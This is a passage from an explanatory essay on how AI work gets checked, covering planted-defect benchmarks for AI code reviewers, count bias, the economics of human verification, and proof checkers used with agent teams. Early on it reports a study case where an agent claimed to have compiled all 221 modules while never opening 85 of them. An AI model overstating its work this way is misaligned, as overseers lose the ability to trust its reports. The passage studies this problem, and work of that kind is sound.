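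Such a test can show how many defects a reviewer missed, which readers can't tell from the reviews alone. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers on pull requests with known defects. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them and missed two of the four planted defects.

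Planted faults can also mislead. If they are simple edits, a model's score may be too high, as the experiment with circuit designs showed.

Planting too many faults together can make a model's score too low. Models find a smaller share of security flaws as the number in a file rises, which Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call count bias in *MultiVulnBench*. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 46% in files with nine.

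Reviewers may also look harder when they expect faults. The model in *Counting the Bandages* was given the error rate, the cost of a lookup and the cost of a missed error. In almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, and it switched to checking everything near the error rate at which that became worthwhile. People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, according to *Flow-by-Flow*. A company that plants a fault in every third change may therefore overestimate how carefully its reviewers check ordinary work.

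To measure whether a reviewer questions the requirement, someone would have to plant a mistake in the specification, such as pounds instead of kilograms, and see who asks about it. Edits to the code don't test this.

### Is checking becoming the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the shortage of human checking will limit what the economy gains from AI. In their model, a firm gives a task to an agent when the agent costs less than a person. It can rely on the result only if someone can also check it for less than the firm is willing to pay. Computing power keeps lowering the first cost, but the second depends on people:

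cost of checking = expert's wage × time until a mistake shows / expert's experience

A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but wear in pump seals may take years to show. A long delay makes checking more expensive even if reading the work takes only an hour, because somebody stays responsible the whole time. Experienced people check faster, but their higher wages may outweigh the time saved. They may also become scarcer as agents take over the routine work that used to train them.

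Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will have to ration checks and rely on samples. They expect firms to pay for experts where failure is expensive, as in health care, and to release unchecked work where other people bear the harm. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses a different model, in which owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, but shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification would still leave society better off.

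One reply is that language models are making checking cheaper too. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools, it should become less of a limit as the tools improve. Monperrus expects agents to take over nearly all routine review. Catalini and colleagues include cheap AI checking in their model, but warn that it creates false confidence when the checker makes the same mistakes as the builder.

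The paper's conclusion follows partly from its definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a unit test, it falls under execution instead of verification in the model. The verification that remains is hard to automate by definition, and the paper doesn't measure how much of it there is.

Price is probably not the main obstacle to using models to check work. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having a model check every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to two to four times that of the agent alone. For a small change, that is still likely to be far less than an outside engineer charges for an hour.

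Proof checkers support the reply better, because they don't share a model's mistakes. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing a small group of Claude agents for five weeks. They produced a compiler, a processor design and over 320,000 lines of mathematics in Lean, and no person reviewed the proofs. Before work began, Hickey wrote down each objective in plain language, had agents search it for gaps, and answered their questions.

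Hickey is a specialist in formal methods. The processor had not yet been manufactured, and only 288 of the 902 storage elements in the first submitted design came from parts that Lean had checked. Lean removed the need to read proofs, but someone still had to decide what the agents should prove. During one measured period of nearly five days, Hickey spent about 37 hours working with the agents, or nearly eight hours a day.
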